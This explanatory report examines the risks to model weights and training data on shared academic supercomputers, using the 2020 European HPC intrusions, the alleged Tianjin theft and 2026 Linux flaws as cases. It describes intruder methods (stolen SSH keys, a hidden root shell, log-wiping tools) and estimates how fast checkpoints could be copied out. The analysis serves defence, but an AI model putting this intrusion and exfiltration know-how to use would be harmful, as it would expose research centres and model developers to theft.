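# Security of shared academic supercomputers used to train national language models

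## What are shared academic supercomputers, and which national models were trained on them?

A supercomputer consists of many separate computers, often thousands, connected by a very fast network so they can work on a single calculation. Governments pay for most of the largest ones open to scientists. National centres or universities run them, and researchers from many institutions use them at the same time for weather forecasts, molecular simulations, astronomy and, increasingly, artificial intelligence.

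Several countries have used these machines to train national models. Public bodies back these language models so that a country or region has one for its own languages and institutions. Switzerland trained Apertus on Alps, the supercomputer of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. Spain trained Salamandra on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. The public machines already existed, and renting or building a private cluster on that scale would have been expensive.

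Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights are saved in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The developers of a national model may want to keep its weights private, temporarily or permanently, but when the model is on a public supercomputer, the weights are on a machine where thousands of other people have accounts.

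### One training job, from login to checkpoint

The training run for the larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion weights (70B), is unusually well documented because the engineers who supported it described it in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). The run used every part of a supercomputer that matters for security.

Users connect to a supercomputer through a login node, an internet-facing computer where they edit scripts, move files and start jobs, but don't train models. All users share the same few login nodes. LUMI, the European machine that the Finnish centre CSC hosts, has four, according to *Getting Access to LUMI*, a course page for Belgian users. People reach them with SSH keys, which are files used in place of a password.

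From there the user submits a job to the scheduler, usually a program called Slurm. A job is a request for a certain number of computers for a certain number of hours, and the scheduler queues it until enough of them are free. Centres cap how long a job may run, and training a large model takes far longer than the cap. The Apertus team therefore chained jobs so that each one started after the previous one ended. Slurm signalled the program shortly before time ran out so that it could save its work and stop cleanly. The 70B run lasted roughly three months and used over 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour).

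The calculation runs on compute nodes. Alps has 2,688 nodes of the kind used to train Apertus, each with four Nvidia GH200 chips, and the training used up to 4,096 of these 10,752 chips at a time. Users supplied the software on the nodes. CSCS lets research groups bring containers, which are files that package a program with all the libraries it needs, instead of requiring everyone to use a centrally maintained set of software.

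All the nodes read from and write to one parallel file system, a very large shared disk built for thousands of simultaneous connections. The Apertus training text took up about 63 TB on it, in some 2,800 files. Coles and colleagues traced much of the early instability in training speed to this storage, where other people's unrelated jobs kept slowing the run. Moving the data to faster flash disks helped a lot, though other users' traffic still caused small slowdowns.

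During training, the program regularly saves a checkpoint to disk, which is a copy of the model's weights and usually of other data needed to resume training. If a node crashes or the job reaches its time limit, the team can restart from the last checkpoint instead of from the beginning. The Apertus run saved a checkpoint every 250 training steps. In the engineers' scaling tests, each step covered 16.8 million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and each GPU processed about 723 tokens per second. If the production run used the same settings, 4,096 GPUs would have saved a new copy of the model to the shared disks about every 24 minutes.

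### How big a checkpoint is

The size follows from simple multiplication. Developers usually publish weights at 2 bytes per number, so a 70B model makes a file of

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB.

A checkpoint for resuming training is much bigger. Suppose it stores each weight at full 32-bit precision, which takes 4 bytes. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, commonly keeps two running averages for every weight at 4 bytes each. That gives

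70 billion × (4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 840 GB.

Some optimisers keep more than two values, which makes their files larger. This fits with experience at CSCS, where regular checkpointing can produce terabytes of data across thousands of files (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025, *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX*).

A thief who only wants to run the model can discard the optimiser's numbers and round each weight to 2 bytes. That leaves 140 GB, a sixth of the total, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

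Training also produces many checkpoints, which are saved copies of the training state. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens at 16.8 million per step, which works out to about 890,000 steps and some 3,600 checkpoints. At 840 GB each, keeping them all would take 3 PB, a lot for one project but possible on a machine with 100 PB of hard disk. Teams delete most checkpoints as they go and largely decide how soon. LUMI's rules allow the centre to erase files in its temporary "scratch" space after 90 days, but as of March 2026 it had not started doing so.

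### Projects and allocations

Users get access to these machines through a project, rather than by buying an account as they would from a cloud provider. A project is a group of users with a shared directory and a grant of computing time, called an allocation, which researchers usually compete for. The Apertus team, for instance, had a grant from CSCS under project number a06, according to the acknowledgements in *Apertus* (2025).

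Many organizations share responsibility for LUMI. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint undertaking for supercomputing, paid half of the cost and owns the machine, while a consortium of 11 countries operates it. Each funder distributes computing time in proportion to what it paid, so EuroHPC allocates half. Belgium allocates about 7.4% through its own competition, which it runs three times a year under its own rules. LUMI's central support team cannot grant or extend allocations.

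A LUMI project gets budgets for processor time, GPU time and storage, and an identifier that also serves as a Linux group. Membership in that group determines who can open the project's files. People can belong to several projects at once, and many first get access through a training course, which has its own project.

The allocations for language models are large. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium building open models for all the official languages of the EU, announced in May that it had won 1.5 million GPU-hours on LUMI for one year (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). By December it had over 10 million more on LUMI, Leonardo in Italy, JUPITER in Germany and MareNostrum 5 (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). That is less than two runs the size of Apertus 70B would use. The project therefore has members, files and credentials on four machines in four countries.

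### Built for sharing, and slow to change

Commercial AI companies tend to run large uniform clusters for a single purpose, while an academic centre has to serve climate scientists, chemists and AI researchers on the same equipment with a smaller staff. Demand from other users affects how many GPUs a model developer can use. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), training of the 40B Spanish model had to switch between 2,048 and 512 GPUs depending on how busy MareNostrum 5 was.

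The machines also share users. Davenport (2026), a former academic lead for supercomputing at the University of Bath, explains in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* that British researchers start on their university's machine and work up to regional, national and European ones. He says the heaviest users and their research students hold accounts on as many machines as they can. Half of the 400 users of Bath's machine, Balena, were students.

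Updating such a machine is awkward because administrators first have to drain it, letting no new jobs start and waiting for the running ones to finish. With jobs of up to a week, as at Bath, draining can take a week or more, while more and more of the expensive hardware sits idle. Bath updated once a year. By 2020 Balena was on a frozen release of its operating system, and the company that had assembled the machine had gone into liquidation.

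The problem is not limited to small universities with old machines. Something similar happened on Alps, which was among the ten fastest supercomputers in the world. A flaw in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) kept crashing nodes during the Apertus run. Kernel developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest kernel that worked reliably with the rest of the system still had it in 2025, so CSCS worked around it by patching Nvidia's driver. Coles and colleagues describe the flaw as a stability bug and do not report anyone using it to break in. But a security fix for the kernel would face the same delay, because a new kernel has to work with the GPU driver, the network and the file system all at once, and on Alps even small version mismatches in the network software made training unstable.

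Centres can shorten the wait for software updates. CSCS can use software to divide Alps into separate clusters, and during the Apertus campaign it changed settings on the AI cluster without disturbing the weather forecasters. Bath's replacement machine has two sets of front-end computers, so staff can update one while users work on the other. With either method, staff still have to test a new version against everything else on the machine.

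### The models

The table lists national and regional models whose developers or hosts name the machine. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) is the source for Apertus, including its first version. The Salamandra report and the model card of *ALIA 40b*, the Spanish government-backed 40B model, both name MareNostrum 5. EuroLLM's sizes and release come from *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), and its machine comes from the model card, *EuroLLM 22B*. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes TildeOpen, from the Latvian language-technology company Tilde, and LUMI announced that the model was trained on its machine. The last row comes from OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025). The file sizes are calculated at 2 bytes per weight.

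| Model | Machine and hosting centre | Developer | Size | Year of report or release | Weights public? | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | Alps, CSCS (Switzerland) | ETH Zurich, EPFL, CSCS | 8B and 70B | 2025 | Yes, with intermediate checkpoints | 16 GB and 140 GB |
| Salamandra / ALIA | MareNostrum 5, Barcelona Supercomputing Center (Spain) | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | 2B, 7B and 40B | 2025 | Yes | 4, 14 and 80 GB |
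| EuroLLM-22B | MareNostrum 5, Barcelona Supercomputing Center (Spain) | Universities in Lisbon, Edinburgh and Paris, with companies | 22.6B | 2026 | Yes, with web training data | 45 GB |
| TildeOpen | LUMI, CSC (Finland) | Tilde (Latvia) | 30B | 2026 | Yes | 60 GB |
| Monolingual reference models | LUMI, CSC (Finland) | HPLT and OpenEuroLLM | 38 models of 2.15B | 2025 | Yes, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 4.3 GB each |

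Other models trained on shared academic supercomputers include Poro and Viking (LUMI), Germany's Teuken (Jülich), Italy's Minerva (Leonardo), and the Japanese Swallow and LLM-jp families (ABCI and other machines). Their developers also published the weights.

In October 2026 Xu and colleagues released Apertus 1.5, which was trained further from the 1.0 weights and adds images and sound. The same month *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) presented Icelandic models of up to 1B parameters from a project with a EuroHPC grant on MareNostrum 5. These are encoders, which analyse text rather than write it. EuroLLM's developers have 2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER for a version with speech, images and video, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*. OpenEuroLLM's flagship models were still in preparation in December 2025, and OpenEuroLLM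 (2026) reported more small reference models the following March.

### What there is to protect

Every model in the table can be downloaded, so stealing the finished weights would be pointless. A thief who wanted the most capable model would also choose a different one. On MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions, EuroLLM's developers measured 50.8% for their 22B model, 41.9% for Apertus 70B and 74.1% for Qwen-3-32B, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Apertus has improved since then, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail those whose developers publish only the weights.

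Secrecy does matter in the months before release. Developers may want to be first to publish their own results and, more seriously, may not yet know whether the model is safe to publish. Before release, the Apertus 1.5 team tested its models by hand on topics such as chemical and biological weapons and offensive hacking. If a checkpoint leaks before such tests, the team can no longer hold the model back, because copied files can't be recalled. An intruder who can write to the project's directory could also alter a checkpoint that the team then publishes under its own name, and openness does not reduce that risk.

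A model that its owner never means to release is harder to protect, because it has to stay secret for as long as it has value. The table contains no such models. But companies, including Tilde, also train on these machines, and some will want to sell access to their models rather than release them openly. National programmes could also stop releasing their models openly if those models became much more capable.

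Apertus was trained only on openly available text, and its developers publish the list, so an intruder who copied the 63 TB of training files would gain almost nothing. The risk would be much greater for a country that trained a model on licensed newspaper archives, court files or medical records. That text would sit on the same shared storage as the checkpoints, and although training files hold token numbers rather than words, anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn them back into text. An intruder can also recover some of the text from the weights, since language models memorise passages of their training data. The Apertus developers removed personal information from the data before training and took steps to suppress memorisation during training.

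Davenport's rule at Bath was "No sensitive data on HPC", where HPC means the supercomputer. This is sensible for a shared university machine, but a team cannot follow it and also train on medical records there.

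## What happened in May 2020?

In the second week of May 2020, supercomputing centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland disconnected their machines from the internet because intruders had broken in. The intruders had logged in with researchers' stolen credentials, then gained administrator access on several machines. ARCHER, the British national supercomputer in Edinburgh, was closed to users for ten days. The largest machine near Munich took about a month to return to normal.

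### The shutdowns

The warning that reached Edinburgh had started at Jülich, in western Germany. According to Davenport, who ran the response at Bath, Jülich told the German office of Cray, the company that had built ARCHER. That office told Cray's British office, which told the ARCHER team. Two public research centres dealing with the same intruder were thus communicating through a manufacturer, which Davenport lists among the failures of the episode.

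On Monday 11 May the ARCHER team disabled access because of what it called a "security exploitation" on its login nodes, according to SecurityWeek's *Access to UK Supercomputer Suspended Following Cyberattack* (2020). Running and queued jobs continued, but nobody could log in or submit new ones. The same day five machines in the German state of Baden-Württemberg went offline: Hawk in Stuttgart, two clusters in Karlsruhe, one in Ulm and one in Tübingen. The official notice, bwHPC's *IT security incident*, gave users little information beyond a list of the five systems and a promise of news once there was a schedule for reopening them.

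By midweek the ARCHER team was working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and describing "a major issue across the academic community" in a status update that Bitdefender quoted. Corfield (2020) reported in *Danger zone! Brit research supercomputer ARCHER's login nodes exploited in cyber-attack* that the team also told users to change any password or key they had used elsewhere. On Wednesday evening Steffen (2020) asked a mailing list at RWTH Aachen University whether anyone knew which flaw the attackers were using. He included links to the status pages of four centres, and had heard about Jülich only from a blog.

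On Thursday 14 May the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ), which runs SuperMUC-NG near Munich, closed outside access to all its supercomputers "due to a security issue", according to a message to users preserved in LMU's *NOTE: limited remote access* (2020). Jülich announced later that day that it had shut down JURECA, JUDAC and JUWELS, and Dresden's technical university announced the same for Taurus, according to ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* (2020). The Swiss centre CSCS, which later trained Apertus, closed outside access on Saturday "until having restored a safe environment".

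Smaller machines were involved too. RHRK, the computing centre of the university in Kaiserslautern, found signs of the attack on its cluster, Elwetritsch, and on several other Linux systems. Its *World-wide attack on HPC infrastructure* (2020) lists a version-control server and a project-management server among the machines the centre shut down. Some centres seem to have escaped. RWTH Aachen said in its *Statement on attacks on high-performance computing systems* (2020) that, to the best of its knowledge, its cluster was not affected. GWDG, the Göttingen centre, reported in its *Information* that it had looked for traces of this attack and found none.

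It is unclear whether a supercomputer in Barcelona was also affected. The German security researcher Felix von Leitner wrote on his blog on 13 May that one there had shut down after a security problem, and ZDNet reported this as a rumour. Two weeks later, *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), from the Spanish national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, counted nearly a dozen affected supercomputers and data centres in Switzerland, Germany and the UK, but did not mention Spain. However, Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) points out that someone in Spain uploaded a copy of the intruders' software to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service. The uploader may have been a victim or just a curious researcher.

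ARCHER reopened on 21 May. Its users now needed an SSH key with a passphrase as well as a password, and they could not reuse old ones, according to Duo's *Stolen credentials behind supercomputing attacks*. LRZ reopened in early June, but only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., so that staff could watch what users did. SuperMUC-NG was fully available again on 16 June and LRZ's smaller Linux cluster on 1 July.

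### How the intruders moved between centres

SSH keys come in pairs. A user keeps the private key and copies the public key to every machine they want to log in to. Those machines then admit anyone who has the private key. The program that makes the keys asks for a passphrase to lock the private key, but many people leave it empty because typing it dozens of times a day is tedious. Administrators have only the public key, so, as Davenport notes, they cannot tell whether the user has protected the private key or even which computer it is on.

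Davenport calls two other files stored next to the keys "the answer to a villain's prayer". The first, known_hosts, lists every machine the user has connected to. The second, config, is optional and holds the address of each remote machine, the username there, which key to use, and how to pass through any gateway in front of it.

Suppose an intruder controls a physicist's account in Munich that contains a private key with no passphrase. The intruder copies the key, uses the two files to find out where it works, and logs in to Edinburgh as the physicist. This looks like a normal login by a registered user. If the physicist is a heavy user, the files may well list several national centres.

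An anonymous poster on the technology forum Slashdot, who claimed to work in British supercomputing, described this pattern on 13 May. The intruders were using unprotected keys to move between systems, gaining root on some of them, and then looking for more keys. The post is better evidence than most anonymous posts because it gave two internet addresses in China that the attackers were using, and Cado Security noticed that both appeared in an official advisory published two days later.

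Root access helps an intruder spread to other machines because it opens every user's home directory, including all their private keys. An ordinary account can open only its owner's files and whatever colleagues have shared. If an intruder gets in through one careless user's account and gains root, the careful users' files are exposed too.

A passphrase would have helped less than it seems, because a doctored SSH program can record passwords and passphrases as people type them. Some victims found that the intruders had tampered with the SSH program, according to the advisory, which Duo's *Supercomputer sites still struggling after attacks* quotes at length. Not every victim had found a doctored program, however, and the advisory states that it was not fully understood how the credentials were stolen.

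The centres had little control over their weakest point, the computers that scientists connected from. Benjamin Adjei, a member of the Bavarian parliament, asked in written questions (*IT-Sicherheit in systemkritischen Einrichtungen*, 2020) whether stricter security would have prevented the attacks. The state's science ministry replied in August that scientists have to be able to reach the supercomputers from outside, and that the computers they use to do so are not under the centres' authority and so pose "a certain risk". LRZ had been certified since 2019 to ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

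### Root, and two hidden files

The intruders left the same two small programs on many of the machines, usually in the Linux directory for font settings. Helling (2020), a physicist in Munich with an ordinary account on one of the affected servers, found them there and analyzed them in an evening.

The first, .fonts, is a program of about 6 kilobytes owned by root, the administrator account. The intruders had turned on a Linux setting that makes a program run with its owner's rights no matter who starts it, so anyone who knew about the file could start it from an ordinary account and get an administrator's command line. The intruders therefore had to gain root access only once on each machine, and could later regain it from any stolen account.

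The second program, .low, removes traces of a given username and computer name from 16 log files, including the records of who logged in and when, and the system's security audit log. The log file names inside the program are scrambled, so a simple text search of it finds nothing suspicious.

Helling thought that leaving such a program in plain view was not very secretive, even with a name that starts with a dot, which hides it from a normal directory listing. Both files were dated 5 April 2018, so the program may have gone unnoticed for more than two years. But anyone with root access can set a file's date to anything, and Helling couldn't check the date because he had no access to the backups. The genuine font settings file beside them had the same date, which suggests that the intruders may have copied that date to blend in. RHRK therefore told administrators to check a second timestamp,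 which Linux updates automatically when a file changes and which is harder to fake.

The intruders compiled the programs separately on each victim's machine, so the copies did not all match and administrators could not rely on searching for one digital fingerprint. Cado Security published fingerprints of eight copies of the log cleaner, and one matches the copy in a warning that circulated among British centres on 13 May. The attacks in different countries therefore probably shared a toolkit.

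It is still unclear how the intruders first became root. The usual explanation, that they exploited a Linux kernel flaw catalogued in 2019 as CVE-2019-15666, comes from the anonymous Slashdot poster, who qualified it with "possibly". Cado quoted the post, and ZDNet then reported, citing an analysis by Cado's co-founder Chris Doman, that the attackers "appear to have used" the flaw. Cado's published analysis contains no independent evidence for this, though Doman may have known more than the company published.

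If the intruders used a flaw from 2019, centres that had kept up with their updates would have been safe. Davenport thinks they used a zero-day, a flaw that had no fix yet, in which case updates would not have helped. In June 2026 he wrote that the community outside classified circles still did not know which it was.

### Eleven days at Bath

The University of Bath had no security incident plan for Balena, its cluster with the frozen operating system. No IT staff were on campus because of Covid, and on Monday 18 May the university was due to hold online exams through its teaching platform for the first time.

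The first warning arrived at 23:23 on Monday 11 May, when the cluster's manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded an email to the system administrator. Davenport considers its subject line, "Issues with ARCHER and (potentially) Cirrus", weak. At 13:36 the next day, the system administrator, the IT security manager and a research software engineer set up a group chat and asked Davenport to take command. An hour later he forwarded an alert about a "fairly co-ordinated attack" on British centres.

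By 18:04 on Tuesday the administrator had seen no sign that the intruders had root on Balena, but he recommended blocking outgoing connections so that nobody could connect from Bath to another centre. Davenport approved this three minutes later. At 23:01 he approved a draft email to the universities' incident response service, reporting that intruders had accessed both Balena and the university's general Linux service. The Linux service was up to date, and the IT security manager believed it was safe.

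The security manager approved the email on Wednesday morning and the software engineer sent it, but at 09:37 it had still not arrived. Davenport found out that spam filtering was catching all the emails about the incident. At 14:40 the administrator concluded that Balena was compromised, the security manager agreed at 15:07, and by 15:27 the cluster was offline, 40 hours after the first warning. At 22:06 the staff of Isambard, a regional machine, suggested disabling every SSH key, since keys were the likely way in. At 23:58 Bath received the names and fingerprints of the two hidden files. Davenport told his team to ignore the fingerprints and search by name, because nobody has a legitimate reason to give root's rights to a file called .fonts.

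Each person at Bath had one password for everything, including email, the teaching platform, Wi-Fi and Balena. If the intruders had been recording passwords on the cluster, they could have used them across the university. Standard practice would have been to make all 25,000 people change theirs, three days before exams. On Friday morning Davenport instead limited the reset to people who had been active on Balena. He knew that none of the 200 students with accounts there had an exam in the first week, and the deputy director of IT told him the decision was his.

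The reset covered everyone active from 3 to 15 May, which the team thought was the period of the attack. If the team dated the start correctly, the intruders had been on Balena for eight days before anyone at Bath heard of a problem.

The administrator tried to rebuild Balena with a newer release of its operating system, but the storage system, which came from a different supplier, caused trouble. On Wednesday 20 May the team met and chose an updated version of the old release instead. They did not know how the intruders had gained root access, so they had no reason to believe the newer release would keep them out. Balena came back at 15:19 on Friday 22 May, after nine days offline, but the vulnerability the intruders had used may still have been there.

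Davenport thought the improvised team had worked well together, but he was more critical of the flow of information. Bath's chief executive was angry at hearing so little, the regional centres kept information to themselves, and universities with no link to a regional centre knew much less than Bath did.

### Was it cryptocurrency mining?

Within days, the press settled on cryptocurrency mining as the motive. Mining is the calculation that earns new units of a cryptocurrency, and a thief who runs it on someone else's computer pays nothing for electricity or hardware. There is good evidence of mining on some machines. On 15 May, the security team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), a federation of research computing centres, published an advisory about a group that was targeting academic data centres to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. The intruders used some of the captured machines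 for mining and others to relay the traffic. They hid their activity with a malicious kernel module and other methods, and on at least one machine they mined only at night.

The advisory covered two incidents, which may not be related. Infosecurity Magazine called them "potentially related" and reported that both aimed to mine cryptocurrency. But Duo reported that one set of attacks installed mining software, while the other installed only the root program and the log cleaner. Those two files were the ones found in Munich, Kaiserslautern and Britain.

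Cado Security argued that the two were linked. In both, the attackers logged in from the same hacked computer at a university in Kraków. The server that coordinated the mining also shared a security certificate with eight others, including one in a Chinese research network linked to both incidents and one in a supercomputing cluster at an American university. This makes it plausible that a single group was responsible, but it does not show that the group mined on every machine it entered. Mining is an odd use for a program whose main purpose is to let someone back in unnoticed, though a patient miner might have been collecting machines to use later.

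The people who ran the affected machines were mostly sceptical of the mining explanation. Edinburgh rejected it most firmly. "Reports in the media suggesting that this issue was cryptocurrency mining related are incorrect," its spokesman said in a statement carried by The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage. EGI (2020) was more careful than the headlines, saying in its statement of 20 May that mining malware had affected the targets "in some instances" and that it had no evidence of intrusions at its member data centres.

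In LRZ's interview *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), its director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, called both cryptocurrency mining and the theft of Covid research "mere theories". He said that LRZ monitors its machines constantly and would notice the sudden rise in power use that mining would cause. He thought the theft of Covid research was just as unlikely, because LRZ had no large Covid projects when the first hacks were observed at the start of 2020, outsiders would find the data hard to use, and scientists publish such results anyway. The last reason would not apply to a language model that its owner wanted to keep private. If the first hacks date from the start of the year, the intrusions began months before the shutdowns in May.

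Suspicion also fell on China, because many of the logins came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and another Chinese research network. This is weak evidence, since the attackers connected through hacked computers and Tor, a network that hides users' locations, so an address identifies only the last computer they went through. Kranzlmüller said there was no evidence for the suspicion.

The police do not appear to have published who was responsible or why. The Bavarian ministry told Adjei on 12 August 2020 that the culprits and their motives were unknown. The state criminal police were investigating in coordination with federal agencies, and the cyber unit of Bavaria's domestic intelligence service was taking part. That unit handles any attack on essential institutions, as well as cases that may involve a foreign state, so its involvement is only weak evidence of who was suspected.

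Later research found a second group that had been stealing credentials from supercomputers. In February 2021 the security company ESET (2021) described Kobalos, a backdoor it had found in several large clusters, as well as at an Asian internet provider and an American security firm. On most infected machines the operators had also replaced the SSH program with one that recorded usernames and passwords. The security team at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, told ESET that Kobalos was older than the other incidents. ESET found no mining software with it and could not connect it to the mining attacks or work out what its operators wanted.

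### Did the intruders take data?

Edinburgh's spokesman said there was no evidence that the incident had affected research, client or personal data. Bath was more guarded on 19 May, saying it had evidence of preparatory work by the hackers but no evidence either way about theft. Bath's security manager had confirmed at 08:58 on 13 May that the university did not need to notify anyone under data protection law, nearly six hours before the team realised that intruders had compromised Balena. Davenport's timeline has no later entry about notification.

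Investigators were still looking into whether anyone had stolen or falsified data at LRZ when the centre's newsletter went out on 4 June (LRZ, 2020). Two months later the Bavarian ministry wrote that, as far as it knew, attacks on universities in the previous ten years had not led to any theft of unpublished research. That statement was about universities, and LRZ belongs to the Bavarian Academy of Sciences. For research institutions outside the state's control, the ministry said it did not know whether attempts to reach research data had succeeded.

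All these statements have the same weakness. Finding no trace of theft on these machines proves little, because the intruders had root access, which let them read any unencrypted file, and a tool for deleting the records of their visits. Helling therefore advised his colleagues in Munich to consider all data on the affected machines compromised. At least one of those machines gave access to the home directory of everyone with a physics account.

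Records kept outside the machine are harder to erase, and Kranzlmüller said LRZ would have noticed a large amount of data leaving all at once without prior arrangement. Such monitoring could catch the theft of a climate archive but miss the theft of a language model. The weights of a 70B model take up 140 GB, and in early May 2020 the network that LRZ runs for Munich's universities carried up to about 1,500 TB a day, more than ten thousand times as much. A careful thief could also spread the copying over several weeks.

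## Have supercomputing centres been broken into since?

In May 2026 intruders broke into the national supercomputers of Singapore and South Africa within three days of each other, and both operators confirmed the break-ins. Since February 2026 a seller has also been offering 10 petabytes (PB) of files supposedly taken from a Chinese supercomputing centre. No Chinese authority has confirmed that theft. If it happened as the seller claims, a thief can take data out of such a centre in bulk without the operators noticing, which has been an open question since 2020.

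### The alleged theft from Tianjin

The National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin opened in 2009 as the first of its kind in China. It serves more than 6,000 clients, including science and defence agencies, according to Yee's CNN article *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*. The centre claims nearly 10,000 on its website, according to *Tianjin supercomputer breach* (2026) on the aviation site Fliegerfaust. Most of these clients have little reason to run their own supercomputer, so weapons designers and civilian scientists use the same one.

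On 4 February someone calling themselves airborneshark1 offered the files on a criminal forum, according to SpyCloud's *February Cybercrime Update* (2026). Two days later an account named FlamingChina, which SpyCloud thinks the same person runs, posted a sample on Telegram.

The samples are the best evidence of a break-in. Marc Hofer, a cybersecurity researcher, examined a few gigabytes of them for *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, on his blog NetAskari, and judged them genuine. He found screenshots of internal directories and user credentials, simulations of weapons hitting targets, and a 2025 test report on bunker-busting ammunition that its authors had classified for ten years. SpyCloud found a user manual for a cluster called HPC1 and a folder of work on stealth aircraft that included a pirated copy of a commercial simulation program. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security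 company SentinelOne, told Yee that the files were "exactly what I would expect to see from the supercomputing center". Some of them, including the manual, could have come from one client's account. But Cary thought the range of the samples reflected the range of the centre's customers, which suggests that the thief could read more than one client's files.

All the information about the scale of the theft comes from the seller. Hofer reported in *NSCC hack*, his follow-up on NetAskari, that in March an account claiming to be the hacker told him the break-in had been through a compromised VPN domain controller. A VPN is an encrypted connection into an organisation's internal network, and a domain controller is a server that checks logins for a whole network, so someone who controls one may be able to log in as many different users. The account said that a botnet, a network of computers under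 the hacker's control, had then copied the data out piece by piece over about six months and was now storing it. It also claimed that it still had access and had not yet sold anything. Hofer saw a screenshot of the storage that fitted the 10 PB figure, but he received no new files.

There are several reasons to doubt the claim. According to SpyCloud, the listing of 4 February asked for 10 Monero, about $320, for the whole collection, which is oddly low for a country's weapons research. Hofer, however, wrote that the first sales post charged $3,000 to see the list of files, and that a later post offered everything to the highest bidder. CNN reported a price of hundreds of thousands of dollars for full access. Vx-underground, a well-known malware archivist, had never come across the name FlamingChina and estimated that storing 10 PB would cost about $43,000 a month, according to PC Gamer's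 *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026). The sellers would avoid that cost if they had a botnet storing the data on other people's computers.

Hofer thought someone would eventually have noticed a constant outflow of data this large, and he suspected inside help. But Cary thought that sending small amounts to many servers would have made an alarm less likely, and he did not find the technique remarkable.

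CNN could not verify where the files came from, and the Chinese ministry and the internet regulator it approached had not commented publicly by 10 April. Fliegerfaust checked the centre's notices page that day and found nothing newer than June 2023. No official confirmation or denial appears to have followed. Someone probably obtained real files from the centre, but the 10 PB figure is much less certain.

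### How quickly a model could leave

The claimed rate is easy to work out. Six months is about 182 days, or 15.7 million seconds, so

10 PB ÷ 15.7 million seconds ≈ 0.64 GB per second, or 55 TB a day.

At that speed the 140 GB file of a 70B model would leave in

140 GB ÷ 0.64 GB per second ≈ 220 seconds,

which is under four minutes. A full checkpoint of 840 GB, with the optimiser's data, would take about 22 minutes. By the estimate given earlier, the Apertus run saved one about every 24 minutes, so a thief working at this rate could have copied every checkpoint as the training program produced it.

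If the seller instead exaggerated a thousandfold and took only 10 TB, the average speed falls to 0.64 MB per second, slower than an ordinary home connection. At that speed, the 140 GB file could still be copied out in two and a half days. The dispute over the 10 PB therefore hardly matters to someone guarding a language model, though it matters a great deal to the centre's other clients. Hofer's argument that the operators would have noticed is also much weaker for a file of this size, because copying it over the same six months would add less than 1 GB a day to the centre's traffic.

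But the seller has publicly shown much less than that. A few gigabytes is about the size of a 2B model, the smallest in the Salamandra family.

### Spring 2026: two flaws in Linux

Details of Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, became public on 29 April 2026. It allows local privilege escalation, meaning that someone with an ordinary account can become root. This is a more serious problem on a machine with thousands of accounts than on a server with five trusted administrators.

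CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, warned that the flaw affected every mainstream version of Linux with a kernel built since 2017. Kernel developers had fixed it on 1 April, but no distributor had shipped the repaired kernel when CERT-EU wrote its advisory, and a working exploit was already public. Centres therefore had to use a temporary workaround or keep their users out.

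Norway's national computing service restricted access to some systems, including login nodes, on 30 April, according to Sigma2's *Security incident, copy.fail* (2026). Heidelberg University disabled all the login nodes of its Helix cluster the same day and resolved the problem by late afternoon. Its notice, *HPC not available due to linux security vulnerability*, attributes the closure to "a serious security breach", but the title suggests the closure was a precaution, like Norway's.

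The National Supercomputing Centre Singapore (NSCC) then closed both its machines, ASPIRE 2A and ASPIRE 2A+, from 8 to 11 May to protect them against a second root flaw, Dirty Frag. It announced the closure in *Urgent Maintenance for ASPIRE2A & 2A+ System on 8 May 2026, 9AM* (2026). On 22 May, ASPIRE 2A had an actual incident.

### Singapore

NSCC isolated ASPIRE 2A and closed it to users. In *Ongoing System Security Review for ASPIRE 2A* (2026), NSCC told users it had finished analysing the incident and hoped to reopen on 8 June. Before the reopening, staff rebuilt the system and scanned every user's home directory for leftover malware, while outside specialists reviewed the results. A fault in the machine's internal network then made the storage unstable, which delayed the reopening further.

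When ASPIRE 2A came back online, every user had to change their password and upload a new SSH key. Later in June, NSCC disabled login by SSH key, leaving passwords as the only way in (*Change to SSH Access Method for ASPIRE 2A and ASPIRE 2A+ System*, 2026). ARCHER had responded to the 2020 intrusions by requiring both a key and a password. NSCC's rule makes stolen keys useless, which suggests it was most worried about keys, but the rule doesn't protect against a doctored SSH program of the kind found in 2020. In August, NSCC also began patching ASPIRE 2A's login nodes every month (NSCC, 2026).

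Singapore's minister for trade and industry gave Parliament the fullest official account in September. In *Written reply to PQ on Release of investigation reports into cybersecurity incidents*, Tan (2026) wrote that investigators found no evidence that the attackers had compromised or copied data. External forensic specialists took part, so this is stronger evidence than a centre's own first impression. It is hard to judge how much stronger, because Tan did not say whether the attackers had gained root access, which would have let them delete traces, or whether the investigators had records from outside the machine to check.

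His answer also covered a break-in on 24 July at Exanet, the scientific network of A*STAR, Singapore's main public research agency. The agency blocked SSH and remote-desktop connections across Exanet while it investigated, which cut some of its scientists off from the supercomputers. NSCC saw no sign that the attack had reached its machines.

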